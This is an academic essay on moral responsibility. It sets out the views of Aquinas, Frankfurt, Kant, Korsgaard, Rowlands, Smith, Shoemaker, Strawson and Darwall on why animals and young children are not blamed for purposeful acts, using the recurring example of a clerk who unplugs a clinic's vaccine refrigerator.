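Aquinas moves quickly from knowing an end perfectly to being able to refuse it. Consider a different clerk, to whom nothing but a lower bill ever seems good. She can list every way of lowering it, work out what each would save, and choose among them. She knows that saving is her aim and that these are the means to it. But she can't refuse the aim, because nothing else seems good to her. So knowing how means relate to an end isn't enough to give an agent the power to refuse that end.

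Aquinas thinks there are real cases of this kind. The blessed in heaven see God and fully understand that happiness lies in loving him, so they cannot help loving him. Hoffmann and Michon take this to show that a perfectly voluntary act doesn't always need an alternative. Ordinary people are in the same position with happiness in general, because an agent can decline an end only if the end seems not good in some respect, and nobody can find anything bad in happiness in general.

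He supplies this missing premise in the article on choice, where he says the will is fixed on the good in general but not on any particular good. Simpson (2001), in *Thomas Aquinas' concept of freedom*, finds three grounds for free choice in his work: the will isn't tied to any particular good, a person can review her own judgments, and every created thing is good in some ways and lacking in others. A lower electricity bill is good because it leaves money for other things, and bad if the clinic loses its vaccines as a result. The first clerk can see both sides, so she can refuse the saving. Her knowledge of means matters because it tells her what the clinic would lose, but she must also care about something other than the saving.

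Aquinas thinks an agent can't refuse every end. He argues in *Man's Ultimate End* that a series of ends can't go back forever, because without a last end nobody would want anything. Hoffmann and Michon mention his example of someone who needs a ship because he wants to cross the sea. That person can give up the crossing, but not the wish to be happy, which Aquinas thinks is part of having a will. On this view, an agent can be master of its acts without having chosen its deepest aim.

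### Universals and instruments

Comparing a saving with a batch of vaccines seems to require a general idea of what is good. Aquinas thinks that only an intellect can have general ideas, or *universals*, and that an intellect can't be a material thing. Andrews sets out the argument from the *Disputed Questions on Evil* in *Free Will vs. Free Choice in Aquinas' De Malo*. A stone's nature is wholly contained in its matter and gives it a single tendency, to fall. An animal also takes in what its senses present, so its behaviour varies with its surroundings. But the senses present only particular things, and each situation still produces a single response. Since the intellect isn't contained in matter, its ideas are general, and general ideas leave the details open. An architect who has decided to build a house, for example, can still make it round or square.

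An agent plausibly needs general ideas to weigh one end against another. The claim that only something immaterial can have such ideas is much stronger. If it is false, the account of the clerk does not change, because she can weigh the money against the vaccines whether she does it with an immaterial intellect or with her brain. But Aquinas could no longer rule out in advance that an animal or machine could do the same, and we would have to examine them to find out.

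Aquinas also used immateriality to answer determinism, and this use is harder to do without. Some people held that the stars and planets determine everything that happens on earth, including human choices. Aquinas replied, as Hoffmann and Michon explain, that the heavens may necessitate what animals do by acting on their senses, but that nothing material can necessitate the intellect or the will. Anyone who believes that people think with their brains can't give this reply. The example of the architect doesn't help either, because his idea of a house leaves the shape open, but his training or his budget may still settle it. Andrews raises a similar worry that if a person's perceptions and general ideas together always led her to one conclusion, she would be as "determined to one" as the sheep, however much more complicated her decisions were.

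The claim that non-rational nature is God's instrument is easier to drop. Aquinas uses it to explain the order in what plants and animals do, and natural selection now explains a great deal of that order. He doesn't appeal to it in the article on the voluntary, which contains all four steps from knowledge to blame. It also couldn't distinguish animals from people by itself, because he believes that God moves human wills too. Hoffmann and Michon quote his explanation of how there can still be merit and demerit. There would be neither if something else moved the will and the will did not move itself at all, but a will that something else moves can also move itself. So an agent isn't excused merely because someone else moves it. It also matters whether the agent directs itself, which Aquinas determines by looking at how it knows its ends.

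### Must the choice be undetermined?

Aquinas argues for free choice on the practical ground that advice, commands, prohibitions, rewards and punishments would be pointless without it. But he also accepts that blows and favours work in training animals, which he thinks lack free choice, so rewards and punishments can have a point without it. The argument is stronger if it concerns rewards and punishments that people *deserve*, and elsewhere he does speak of just reward and punishment. But the clerk hardly seems to deserve blame if her judgment fixed her choice and something outside her control fixed her judgment.

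Hoffmann and Michon explain the threat. By the time the clerk chooses, her final judgment that she should unplug the refrigerator is in the past, and she can't change it. It also isn't up to her whether such a judgment leads to the choice. So on this view, called *intellectual determinism*, it isn't up to her to choose otherwise. *Compatibilists* think a choice can be free even if earlier events made it inevitable, while *libertarians* think that we make free choices and that nothing makes them inevitable.

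Thirteenth-century critics, including Henry of Ghent, accused Aquinas of intellectual determinism, and his modern readers still disagree about whether they were right. Jeffrey Hause thinks there are good grounds for the deterministic reading, since the intellect doesn't control what convinces it, and the will can do only what the intellect accounts for. Scott MacDonald replies that people can judge their own judgments and so could have reached different ones, but he doesn't explain why those higher judgments aren't themselves determined. David Gallagher thinks the will helps make a judgment final, and that earlier judgments don't completely determine how it does so. Robert Pasnau thinks the will can overrule a judgment, but that it does so because of a person's long-term goals and dispositions, which together with the rest of the circumstances make the choice inevitable. On Pasnau's reading,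 people are as much subject to necessity as sheep are, but unlike sheep they can check their impulses against higher-level beliefs and desires.

Hoffmann and Michon prefer a libertarian reading, and the text seems to support them. Aquinas says that animals have conditional freedom and contrasts this with human freedom, which would be odd if human freedom were conditional too. They also argue that practical reasoning never forces a conclusion. "I am thirsty, and this water would quench my thirst" is a reason to drink, but a person can always add another premise, such as that somebody else needs the water more. In *Aquinas and Intellectual Determinism*, Hoffmann tests the reading on the angels who sinned, who were supremely intelligent and had no passions or bad habits to mislead them. He thinks that nothing predetermined their choice, and that nothing fully explains why some angels acted for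 a poor reason when others acted for a good one.

All this supports the view that Aquinas *meant* to deny determinism, but it is less clear that he was entitled to. Because a premise could be added, logic doesn't compel the clerk to unplug the refrigerator, but she may still have been unable to think of that premise in that mood and on that morning. Hoffmann and Michon don't claim to have settled the matter, and Andrews admits that Aquinas never clearly explains how the will chooses when nothing necessitates its choice.

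Andrews calls Aquinas a compatibilist, but his reading is much closer to Hoffmann and Michon's than that label suggests. He means that people can be responsible for things they had no power not to do, in the general sense that a runner is responsible for a four-minute mile. For *moral* responsibility, he thinks Aquinas requires that the person could have done otherwise, either at the time or earlier. Aquinas blames a man who kills someone while drunk, since he may no longer be able to control himself but could have stopped drinking. He does not blame a man who has gone mad against his will, who never had such a chance.

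Eleonore Stump disagrees, holding that for Aquinas moral responsibility doesn't require alternatives. She points to passages where Aquinas counts an act as a sin even though sudden passion left no time for choice. Hoffmann and Michon answer that Aquinas thinks a person could have avoided any one of these sins by paying attention, although nobody can pay attention all the time. Simpson also defends the importance of choice against Stump. If Hoffmann and Michon are right, Aquinas could blame Randy for driving past the shop without having decided to, since Randy could have kept his mind on the bourbon.

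Pasnau, MacDonald, and Hoffmann and Michon all accept that people can review their judgments in a way that animals cannot, so the difference between the clerk and the dog remains. They disagree about whether anything determines the result of that review in advance. Someone who thinks that blame is compatible with determinism can therefore accept most of what Aquinas says about knowing an end as an end. A libertarian will also want to know what makes the clerk's final judgment hers to change, and Aquinas does not help much with that question.

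## Why are animals and young children not blamed for what they do on purpose?

A defender of the sufficiency thesis can exclude the thermostat by saying that only a purpose in somebody's mind counts. It is harder to exclude the dog and the four-year-old who unplugged the clinic's refrigerator, because the dog wanted the food, the child wanted her toy to light up, and each pulled the plug for that purpose. Hardly anyone blames them, but this could be mere indulgence unless they lack something that blame requires. Aquinas thought the dog lacked knowledge of its food as an end. Later philosophers have given other answers, most of which don't depend on his view of the intellect.

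### The spider and the addict

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that even animals much simpler than dogs can act in a fuller sense than a person who sneezes or thrashes about in a seizure. His example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, was a spider walking across a table. The spider directly controls the movements of its legs, and those movements have a purpose for the spider. If a draught blew it across the table, its legs might move too, but it wouldn't be walking. Frankfurt thought this contrast was the same in spiders as in people, according to *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*. So a spider can be active in the same sense as the clerk, yet nobody holds spiders responsible for where they walk.

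Seven years earlier, Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, had described how people, unlike spiders, can want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. He called this a *second-order volition*. A *first-order* desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a *second-order* desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. A second-order desire isn't always a volition. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand it, but doesn't want it to make him take the drug. Frankfurt calls a creature with first-order desires but no second-order volitions a *wanton*, and he counts all very young children and all non-human animals that have desires as wantons.

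He illustrates the difference with two addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in. One hates his addiction and fights it. He wants the drug and also wants to stay off it, and he sides with the second desire, so when he takes the drug he is defeated. The other addict may have the same two desires, but he has no preference about which should win, so he isn't defeated when he takes the drug.

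Frankfurt says that a wanton may reason well, deliberate about how to get what it wants, and hold back from one desire because of another. A dog that is hungry but afraid of its owner may hesitate in front of the refrigerator. If Frankfurt is right, though, the dog doesn't care whether the hunger or the fear prevails.

Frankfurt's account is a good explanation of what makes a desire someone's own, but it doesn't quite explain blame. He says that the second addict may be unconcerned about his motives because he can't reflect on them or because he is simply indifferent to evaluating them. These cases seem very different when it comes to blame. An adult who could ask himself whether he wants to be moved by greed, and never bothers to, is surely open to blame if he robs a pharmacy. So if wantonness excuses the dog and the child, it must be because they can't reflect in this way. Frankfurt also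 allows that people may form second-order volitions capriciously and on no moral basis. A creature could therefore care a great deal about which of its desires it acts on and have no idea that it could wrong anyone.

### Kant on persons and things

In *Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant defines a person as a subject to whom actions can be imputed, and a thing as whatever is incapable of this. To *impute* an action to someone is to judge that they are its author, or free cause, so that it counts as their deed and moral law applies to it. Kant adds that we may impute an action and its effects to someone who already knew the law that put him under an obligation.

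Kant thinks that impulses affect human choice without determining it, whereas inclination alone determines what he calls "brute choice". He also says in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* that everything in nature works according to laws, but only rational beings can act according to their *conception* of laws. The dog may behave so regularly that its owner could write down the rule "when food is out of reach, pull away whatever is in front of it", but only the owner has that rule in mind. The clerk acts on something like "I will switch off whatever costs the clinic money", and she can think about that rule as well as follow it. Kant calls such a personal rule a *maxim*. He tests a maxim by asking whether it could also hold as a law for everyone, and if every clerk followed hers, no clinic would have a usable vaccine.

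Kant's account is weakest where it relies on freedom. He accepts that experience can't show us a choice that no impulse determined. He thinks we know we are free only because we recognise, through the moral law, that there are things we must do. That may satisfy someone asking whether she herself is free, but it doesn't help her much to find out whether a dog is. His condition about knowing the law is more useful, because we can often tell whether somebody understands that an action is forbidden. One could accept that condition and remain undecided about the rest of his account.

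Dividing everything into persons and things is also very coarse, because it groups dogs with thermostats and has no obvious place for a four-year-old.

### Stepping back from a motive

Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, puts animals much closer to people. Kohler (2021) explains in *On Christine Korsgaard, Kantianism, and animals* that she holds human and animal actions to the same standard, which is that an agent must constitute and maintain itself through what it does. On this view, a dog acts in a full sense. It even acts on principles, but these come from its instincts, which present food as something to get and a snarling rival as something to flee or fight. The dog then acts accordingly.

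People have instincts too, but Korsgaard thinks they can step back from an instinct or desire and ask whether to act on it. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, Korsgaard (2010) uses the term *normative self-government* for the ability to do something because one thinks one ought to. This differs from Frankfurt's second-order volition, for which it would be enough that the clerk preferred to be the sort of person whom thrift moves. For Korsgaard, the clerk can also ask whether thrift is a good *reason* to unplug this refrigerator, and she can be blamed for answering badly.

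Experiments suggest that some animals, including monkeys and dolphins, keep track of how uncertain they are, although not everyone accepts this interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) points out that this falls short of the kind of reflection Korsgaard means. A monkey that is unsure whether two patterns match has noticed something about its perception, but it hasn't asked whether it ought to want the reward.

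Critics think normative self-government is too demanding a requirement for responsibility, one that many ordinary adults arguably cannot meet. They also point out that we praise people who jump into a river to save a stranger without stopping to think. But Korsgaard's account can be read as requiring only that people have this capacity, not that they use it every time they act. Suppose someone asked the rescuer afterwards whether he should have risked his life with two children at home. Unlike a dog that had pulled someone out, he would understand the question, even if he had never considered it.

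### Insanity and infancy in English law

Courts have had to decide when to excuse people who do harm on purpose. In January 1843 Daniel M'Naghten shot Edward Drummond, the British prime minister's private secretary, apparently mistaking him for the prime minister. M'Naghten believed the Tories were persecuting him. He had a purpose and a plan, but the jury acquitted him on grounds of insanity. The verdict caused an outcry, and the House of Lords asked the judges to state the law. They answered that the accused has a defence if, because of a defect of reason from disease of the mind, he did not know the nature and quality of his act, or did not know that it was wrong.

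The first part of this test covers a man who strangles his neighbour in the belief that he is wringing out a towel. He hasn't strangled anyone intentionally. The second part covers a man who doesn't know that killing his neighbour is wrong. He has a defence even though he is as goal-directed as any murderer, and may know exactly what he is doing and have prepared for it for weeks.

In England and Wales, nobody under ten can be guilty of a crime, however deliberate the act. Until 1998, the law also presumed that children from ten to thirteen were incapable of crime. To convict one, the prosecution had to prove that the child knew the act was seriously wrong and not just naughty.

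These rules can't settle who is morally responsible. A legislature needs a fixed age, and no child becomes answerable overnight on her tenth birthday. But M'Naghten's judges and the old rule about older children both made guilt depend on knowing that the act was wrong, which is close to Kant's condition that the agent must have known the law. (Philosophers who explain responsibility by *reasons-responsiveness*, the ability to recognise reasons and act on them, would say that knowledge isn't enough without some control.)

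In the Middle Ages, European courts tried and publicly punished farm animals, dogs, rodents and even insects. Some scholars think the courts meant the trials as messages to people and didn't sincerely believe that the animals had done wrong. Aquinas took roughly the same view of killing the ox. The trials look absurd to most modern readers, and some philosophers have treated that absurdity as a reason to deny that animals are moral agents.

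### Moral reasons without responsibility

The accounts so far agree that animals lack some connection with morality, but the philosopher Mark Rowlands disputes part of this. In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), he argues that some animals act for moral reasons even though they aren't responsible for what they do. He calls a being that at least sometimes acts for moral reasons a *moral subject*, whether or not it is responsible.

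Suppose a rat sees another rat struggling in water and becomes distressed itself. Biologists believe that many animals "catch" feelings like this automatically. If the mechanism that produces the rat's distress reliably responds to distress in others, and also produces an urge to help, then the rat helps *because* the other is in distress. Rowlands argues that since distress is bad, the rat's feeling tracks the fact that this creature's distress is bad, and that fact is a moral reason. For this, the rat needs only the right kind of link between its feelings and what is good or bad in the situation. It doesn't need to think the word "bad" or examine its feelings.

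He then attacks an argument that he finds in both Aristotelian and Kantian philosophers, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An animal that can't scrutinise its motives can't control them.
2. If it can't control them, it makes no sense to say that it *should* resist them or act on them.
3. If it makes no sense to say this, its motives can't give it moral reasons.

Rowlands rejects the first step. He says that having thoughts about one's motives doesn't explain how anyone controls those motives. If the clerk controls her motives by thinking about them, we still have to explain how she controls that thinking. Frankfurt had seen a similar regress in his own theory, since a person could have desires about her second-order desires, and so on. He answered that a decisive commitment leaves no further question to ask. But someone could be wholeheartedly committed without having any control over that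 commitment, so Frankfurt's answer doesn't give Rowlands the explanation he wants.

A defender of reflection could concede that scrutiny doesn't guarantee control but still think it makes a difference. When the clerk reviews her reason for pulling the plug, she may remember the vaccines, and that thought may change what she does. This requires no extra layer of control. The dog has no such occasion to think of the vaccines. The regress therefore counts against the claim that reflection gives people complete control, but it doesn't show that reflection gives them none.

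Korsgaard would probably reply that Rowlands has misdescribed the rat's motive. Her 2010 lecture responded to scientists who claimed to have found the beginnings of morality in apes' altruism. Mihailov reports that she called such explanations "content based", because they define morality by a typical outcome, such as helping, sharing or reconciliation. She objects that moral motivation also has a distinctive *form*. If the rat helps because the other is in distress, its motive has an admirable content, but the rat isn't moved by the thought that it ought to help. She would then say that the distress gives *us* a moral reason to help the rat in the water, while the other rat merely responds to the distress.

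Korsgaard holds that moral obligation comes from the capacity for reflection, so she naturally requires that capacity in anyone with moral motives. Critics reply that even if reflection gives morality its authority, a creature might respond to morality without reflecting. People felt that murder was bad long before any philosopher justified that view. Whether the rat has a "moral" reason may depend on how one uses the word.

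Fortunately, blame doesn't depend on this choice. Rowlands agrees with Korsgaard that the rat isn't responsible. If he is right about its motives, the sufficiency thesis is in even more trouble, because then a creature can pursue a good end, for a morally good reason, and still not deserve praise. He makes the same point about bad motives with the killing of the toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys in England in 1993. The boys admitted planning to kill a child, and Rowlands thinks their motives were evil even though their age counts against their being full moral agents. (They were just old enough for a criminal trial, and the jury convicted them of murder.)

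Other philosophers doubt that moral subjects can be separated from moral agents, as Rowlands's halfway position requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Borchert and Rumana, Delon, and Simoneau-Gilbert among them. P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment* described resentment as a response to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show in what they do. Several writers have suggested applying the *quality of will* theory of responsibility that grew out of this essay to animals, which also seem able to show ill will.

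Duane, a wild chimpanzee and former alpha male, used to lead females away from the group to have sex with them. When one of them, Lola, repeatedly misunderstood what he wanted, he beat her and threw her out of a tree, and she died of her injuries. People usually blame a man who kills in a frustrated rage, and being overcome by emotion isn't much of a defence. Chimpanzees can restrain their impulses and foresee many consequences of what they do, which raises the question of why Duane shouldn't be blamed too.

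One proposal is that Duane acted wrongly by the standards of his own community, and that other chimpanzees might be right to blame him, though humans should not. This avoids having humans blame a chimpanzee, but it makes it harder to explain why people praise animals. Binti Jua, a gorilla at a zoo in Illinois, cradled an unconscious three-year-old boy who had fallen into her enclosure and kept the other gorillas away until the keepers came. The American Legion gave her a medal. If a gorilla can deserve praise for how she treats a human child, it is hard to see why only chimpanzees may condemn Duane.

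Strawson's essay itself suggests a different answer. He says we withhold resentment, and the demand behind it, from someone we see as wholly lacking a moral sense, meaning someone who could never feel guilt, remorse or obligation. On this view, Duane's excuse would be that he couldn't recognise that anyone was entitled to better treatment from him. Whether chimpanzees can recognise this is partly a question for biologists, and the quality-of-will theorists may turn out to be right about some chimpanzees.

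### What the rats were doing

Rowlands's argument depends on some animals really being moved by the distress of others. The best-known evidence comes from Bartal, Decety and Mason, in *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* (2011). They shut one rat in a narrow tube and left its cagemate free in the surrounding arena. The free rat could open the tube from outside, but nobody had trained it to. Over twelve daily sessions, 23 of 30 free rats learned to open the tube, but only 5 of 40 other rats learned when it was empty or held a toy rat. When a second tube held chocolate chips, the free rats opened both tubes and usually left some of the chocolate for the other rat.

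Another explanation is that the free rats wanted company. Bartal and her colleagues had tried to rule this out by making the door release the trapped rat into a separate compartment, and the free rats kept opening it. But those rats had already learned to open the door when it brought them a companion, so they might have been acting from habit. To test this, Silberberg and colleagues started with the separate compartment in *Desire for Social Contact, Not Empathy, May Explain "Rescue" Behavior in Rats* (2014). The free rats didn't start opening the door regularly until it led to contact.

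Another experiment is harder to explain by a wish for company alone. Sato and colleagues (2015), whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, put one rat in a compartment of water, which rats dislike, and gave a second rat a door it could open to let the first one out. The second rat tended to free the first before taking food, which a wish for company could explain. Rats also learned to open the door faster if they had been in the water themselves, and a wish for company doesn't explain that as easily. Still, a rat that has been in the water may simply find the sight or sound of another rat there more unpleasant, and open the door to stop its own discomfort. The same doubt applies to older experiments in which monkeys went without food when taking it gave another monkey an electric shock.

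These experiments matter a good deal for whether rats care about one another, but less for whether rats are morally responsible. Even the researchers most convinced that the 23 rats acted from empathy had no reason to blame the 7 that left their cagemates in the tube.

### How responsibility grows

It is hard to draw a single line between the clerk on one side and the dog and the young child on the other, because the child will become an adult without crossing any obvious line. Strawson noticed that parents can't treat a young child either as a fully responsible person or as something merely to manage. Their attitude is a compromise that gradually shifts toward treating her as responsible, as "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances." When they punish her, they do it partly to train her and partly because she has begun to deserve it.

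Other accounts can also allow for degrees. Frankfurt says adults may be more or less wanton, since they sometimes act on desires they have no view about. Kant thought the degree to which we impute an action to someone depends on the obstacles they had to overcome. Saving a stranger earns more credit when it takes great sacrifice, and a cool, deliberate wrong is worse than one done in a passion. But these are degrees of praise and blame for beings who are already persons. To account for a growing child, Kant would need degrees of personhood in his sense, and he doesn't supply them here.

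Some recent philosophers think that a child's responsibility also varies with the situation. A seven-year-old may understand that it is unfair to take her brother's share of a cake, but not really grasp what it would mean for a clinic to lose its vaccines. Her parents could fairly blame her for taking the cake but not for the loss of the vaccines. If so, children become responsible for some kinds of action earlier than for others. Animals' responsibility may also vary with the situation. A chimpanzee could have a limited kind of responsibility toward its companions and none toward human property.

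Responsibility comes in degrees, but it doesn't seem to be proportional to how well someone pursues a goal. The man who carefully plans a killing without knowing that it is wrong pursues his goal far better than a clumsy seven-year-old who snatches the cake, yet he seems less to blame. This is a problem for a defender of the sufficiency thesis who says that the dog and the four-year-old are slightly responsible, in proportion to how well they pursue their goals. Children do tend to become more responsible as they get better at pursuing goals, but they become more responsible because they come to see what they owe to other people and check what they want against it. Parents may ask a child why she pulled out the plug even though they can see the toy, partly so that she learns to expect the question.

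## What does it take to answer for an action?

Much of the modern philosophy of action starts from the same question that parents ask the four-year-old: "Why did you do that?" In *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) proposed that an action is intentional when a certain sense of "Why?" applies to it, the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting.

### Anscombe's question

Someone who asks the clerk why she pulled the plug wants to know what she saw in doing it. As Richter explains in *Intention in G.E.M. Anscombe (1919–2001)*, we learn from the answer to such a question what significance the agent took the action to have. "Why did the compressor start?" is a different kind of question, because the compressor had no reason of its own for starting. The warmth of the cabinet caused it to start.

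Sometimes the question doesn't apply even to a person. If the clerk caught the cable with her foot, she could reject the question by truthfully saying "I didn't know I'd done that". But Anscombe thought that someone who answers "No particular reason" has accepted the question, just as "None" is a proper answer to "How much money do you have in your pocket?" The question can also apply to an action under one description but not under another. A clerk who thinks the plug belongs to a heater can say why she is pulling it out, but she will be baffled if someone asks why she is warming the vaccines.

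One can usually ask the question again. The clerk is bending down to reach the plug, she wants the plug to switch off the refrigerator, and she wants the refrigerator off to cut the bill. Thompson (1998), in an encyclopedia article also called *Intention*, points out that these answers run in the opposite order to the agent's reasoning, which goes from the end to the means. The clerk began with the aim of cutting the bill and reasoned from there to reaching the plug. Her answers therefore show that she knows how her means relate to her end, which Aquinas thought the dog did not know.

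This is a test for intention, though, and passing it doesn't establish responsibility. Anscombe accepted that animals have intentions, although they can't express them. "To get at the food" is a good answer to why the dog pulled out the plug, even if the dog's owner has to give it. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls Anscombe's approach "strikingly social", because it explains intention through the questions people ask one another. But the dog takes no part in that exchange. The test also leaves out lapses like Randy's, for which people seem responsible although they had no reason for them.

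### Asking for a justification

T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and Pamela Hieronymi base their theories of responsibility on a related question, which asks for a reason that the agent takes to *justify* what she did. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012), Smith holds that to be morally responsible for something is to be open, in principle, to demands that one justify it. She contrasts such demands with the question "Why are you so short?", which a short person might answer by describing his parents, though it would make no sense to demand that he justify his height.

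The difference, according to Smith, is that his height doesn't reflect his *evaluative judgments*, meaning his judgments about what matters and what counts as a reason for what. She holds that a person is responsible for something if and only if it is rationally connected to such judgments. Besides intentional actions, this includes most beliefs, desires and emotions, and many omissions, because what people notice or forget often depends on what they care about. If Randy forgot the bourbon because his promise didn't matter much to him, his colleagues can reasonably ask him to defend that.

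Scanlon had used a similar idea in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), where he discussed *judgment-sensitive* attitudes, which a rational person would have when she judged that there was enough reason for them and would give up when she judged that there wasn't. Fear of a spider is one, since it ought to go away once she learns that the spider is harmless, but hunger isn't. (Smith notes that Scanlon later backed away from the idea that moral criticism contains a demand for justification.) In Hieronymi's version, someone who intends to do something has settled for herself the question of whether to do it, so other people can ask for the reasons that she took to settle it.

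Someone can be answerable in this sense, as in Duff's, without being to blame. She also need not have thought about her reasons beforehand or be able to remember them now. Smith requires only that the person had reasons she took to justify the action, and that it is reasonable to expect her to defend them.

The last condition excludes the dog. A defender of the sufficiency thesis could say that the dog judged the food worth having, and that pulling out the plug reflected this judgment. That may be true in some thin sense of "judged", but nobody could reasonably expect the dog to defend the judgment, because it has no idea that judgments are things one defends.

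Neil Levy thinks theories like these make it too easy to count as responsible. In *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, Levy calls them "attributionist" because they treat an action as someone's own if it shows where she stands on questions of value. A lack of control excuses her only if it means that the action doesn't show this. Levy objects that this grades people as good or bad without showing that they deserve blame. Smith replies that she means blame in the full sense, since criticising someone morally always involves asking her to justify herself. This clarifies what Smith means by blame, but it doesn't show that it is fair to blame someone for an attitude she couldn't control.

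### One kind of responsibility or three?

Smith was replying to an article by David Shoemaker (2011), *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, whose title she borrowed. Shoemaker argues that there are three kinds of responsibility, and that Scanlon had run two of them together and neglected the third. A review of his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Responsibility from the Margins*, explains what each of them assesses:

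- *Attributability* concerns a person's character. We might call her generous or cowardly.
- *Answerability* concerns her judgment about what she had reason to do.
- *Accountability* concerns her regard for other people. If she violates the basic demands of a relationship, others may sanction her, for example by expressing resentment.

Someone may be responsible in one of these ways but not another. Shoemaker's example is the mother of a serial killer. She thinks her son is worthless, but she can't stop caring about him. If she has no reason for caring, asking her to justify it is pointless, so she isn't answerable for it. Yet her caring shows something deep about who she is, so Shoemaker concludes that she is responsible for it in the attributability sense.

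Smith disagrees on both counts. She suspects that the mother does have reasons, namely the years she and her child have spent together. A woman who gave up her baby for adoption at birth and never heard from him again would probably not feel the same way. Shoemaker thinks that such facts merely explain the mother's love, or else play no part in it. Smith admits that she sees no way to settle this. Her example shows that the love depends on the shared past, but a feeling can depend on the past without the person thinking that the past justifies it.

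Her other argument is stronger. If the mother really has no reasons for her love, Smith doubts that she is responsible for it at all. Obsessive-compulsive disorder also explains much of how a person feels and behaves, but most people don't hold the person responsible for it. Someone who calls Joe a coward for not visiting a friend in hospital will probably take the word back after learning that Joe has a severe form of the disorder. Smith infers that even judgments of character assume that the person could answer for what is being judged. Shoemaker could reply that the mother's love is part of who she is, while the disorder is no part of who Joe really is, but he would then have to explain how to tell the difference.

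Shoemaker and Smith also disagree about a married couple, George and Martha. Every year George gives Martha carnations, her least favourite flowers, although she has dropped plenty of hints. She is disappointed but doesn't resent it. In another version, she discovers that he has been having affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks George is merely answerable for the carnations but accountable for the affairs. Smith replies that George is answerable for both, and that the affairs are simply worse. She imagines Martha finally losing her temper about the flowers. Neither George nor his behaviour has changed, so Martha's outburst can't have given him a new kind of responsibility. This seems right, although it leaves open whether resenting someone requires more of him than asking for his reasons does.

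The clerk is responsible under both theories. The dispute matters more for someone with only some of her abilities, such as a person who can explain his reasons fluently but can't see that anyone else has a claim on him. Smith's theory allows only one verdict on each thing he does, while Shoemaker can call him responsible for the same act in one sense but not in another.

### Resentment and the objective attitude

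Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* approached responsibility from the perspective of the people who blame. He drew attention to the *reactive attitudes*, the feelings people have about how others treat them, including resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings. Shoemaker (2020), in *Responsibility*, illustrates them with someone who steps on your foot. You will naturally resent it, but the resentment fades if you find out that somebody pushed him or that he is a small child. Gary Watson called the first an *excuse* and the second, where nobody could reasonably have demanded better, an *exemption*.

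Strawson says that we take the *objective attitude* toward people who are exempt, regarding them as something to manage, cure or train. This attitude can include pity, fear and even some kinds of love. But Strawson says you can't quarrel or reason with such a person, though you can fight or negotiate with him. The clinic's staff take this attitude toward the dog when they shut it out of the room.

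People sometimes take the same attitude to ordinary adults. The practice manager may be so tired of arguing with the clerk that he fits a lock over the socket, but that doesn't make her any less responsible. Nor does resentment reliably show that its target is responsible, since people also get angry at printers. This is awkward for one reading of Strawson, on which being responsible *consists in* being a proper target of these attitudes by the community's standards. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, critics object that nobody could then criticise a community's practices. On this reading, a medieval court that tried a pig would have been right to hold it responsible as long as the community agreed.

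R. Jay Wallace thinks that facts about responsibility depend on our practices, but that those practices involve a commitment to fairness. So we can criticise the trial of the pig by that standard, because it is unfair to hold a creature to a demand it can't understand. This is a good answer, but it means we have to look at what the pig can do as well as how people feel about it.

Strawson also hoped to show that determinism is irrelevant to blame. Even if determinism is true, not every harm is an accident and not everyone suffers from delusions, so determinism doesn't give everybody one of the usual excuses. This may not reassure someone who worried about whether Aquinas's clerk could have judged differently. Paul Russell objects that determinism might show that normal people lack some ability that blame requires.

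Stephen Darwall gave the most explicit account of what a demand requires of the person who receives it. Suppose again that someone is standing on your foot. You could try to convince him that your pain is bad, which is a reason for anyone to help end it. Or you could tell him to get off, as someone with the *authority* to demand this. Darwall argues that the demand presupposes that he can recognise your authority and move his foot because of it. If he can't, you may be able to push or frighten him off, but you can't hold him to the demand. Watson similarly describes blame as a form of communication that loses its point if the other person can't understand it. *Moral Accountability and Social Norms* goes further, arguing that resentment is fitting only when people can reasonably expect each other to recognise the demand, and that shared social norms can make this possible.

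People blame the dead, who can't recognise anybody's authority, so Darwall's claim is more plausible if it concerns what the dead could recognise when they acted. Coleen Macnamara objects that blame isn't really a demand, and that praise is even less like one. She thinks both call on a person to acknowledge the moral significance of what he did. But someone must understand that significance to acknowledge it, so the abilities that matter on her view are much the same as on Darwall's.

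Susan Wolf's case of JoJo divides these philosophers more sharply. JoJo's father, an evil dictator, brings him up to be as cruel as he is. JoJo tortures people, is happy to be someone who does, and could tell anyone why he does it, but because of his upbringing he can't see that it is wrong. Wolf thinks it may be unfair to blame him, and Watson's early view implies that blaming him has no point. Scanlon and Smith don't accept a terrible upbringing as an excuse in itself, and some attributionists add that blame can be a protest, which a victim may make whether or not the torturer understands it. That seems true of protest, but a victim who demands that JoJo recognise her rights is asking for something he can't do, and Darwall was trying to explain this demand.

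### Three abilities behind an answer

Suppose the manager asks the clerk why she pulled the plug. She says that the clinic had to save money and that she thought the vaccines were out of date. Giving this answer normally draws on three abilities, and it is possible to have some of them without the others.

One candidate is the ability to *produce a justification*. The clinic's lawyer may be better at this than the clerk, though he was never near the refrigerator. He can defend what she did, but he can't answer for it as she can. And if the clerk lost her speech in a stroke the next day, she could no longer say anything in her defence, but she would still have been responsible when she pulled the plug. So producing a justification is neither enough for answerability nor always necessary. It matters because it lets other people examine her reasons. If she had never been able to regard anything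 as a justification, the manager would have no reasons to examine.

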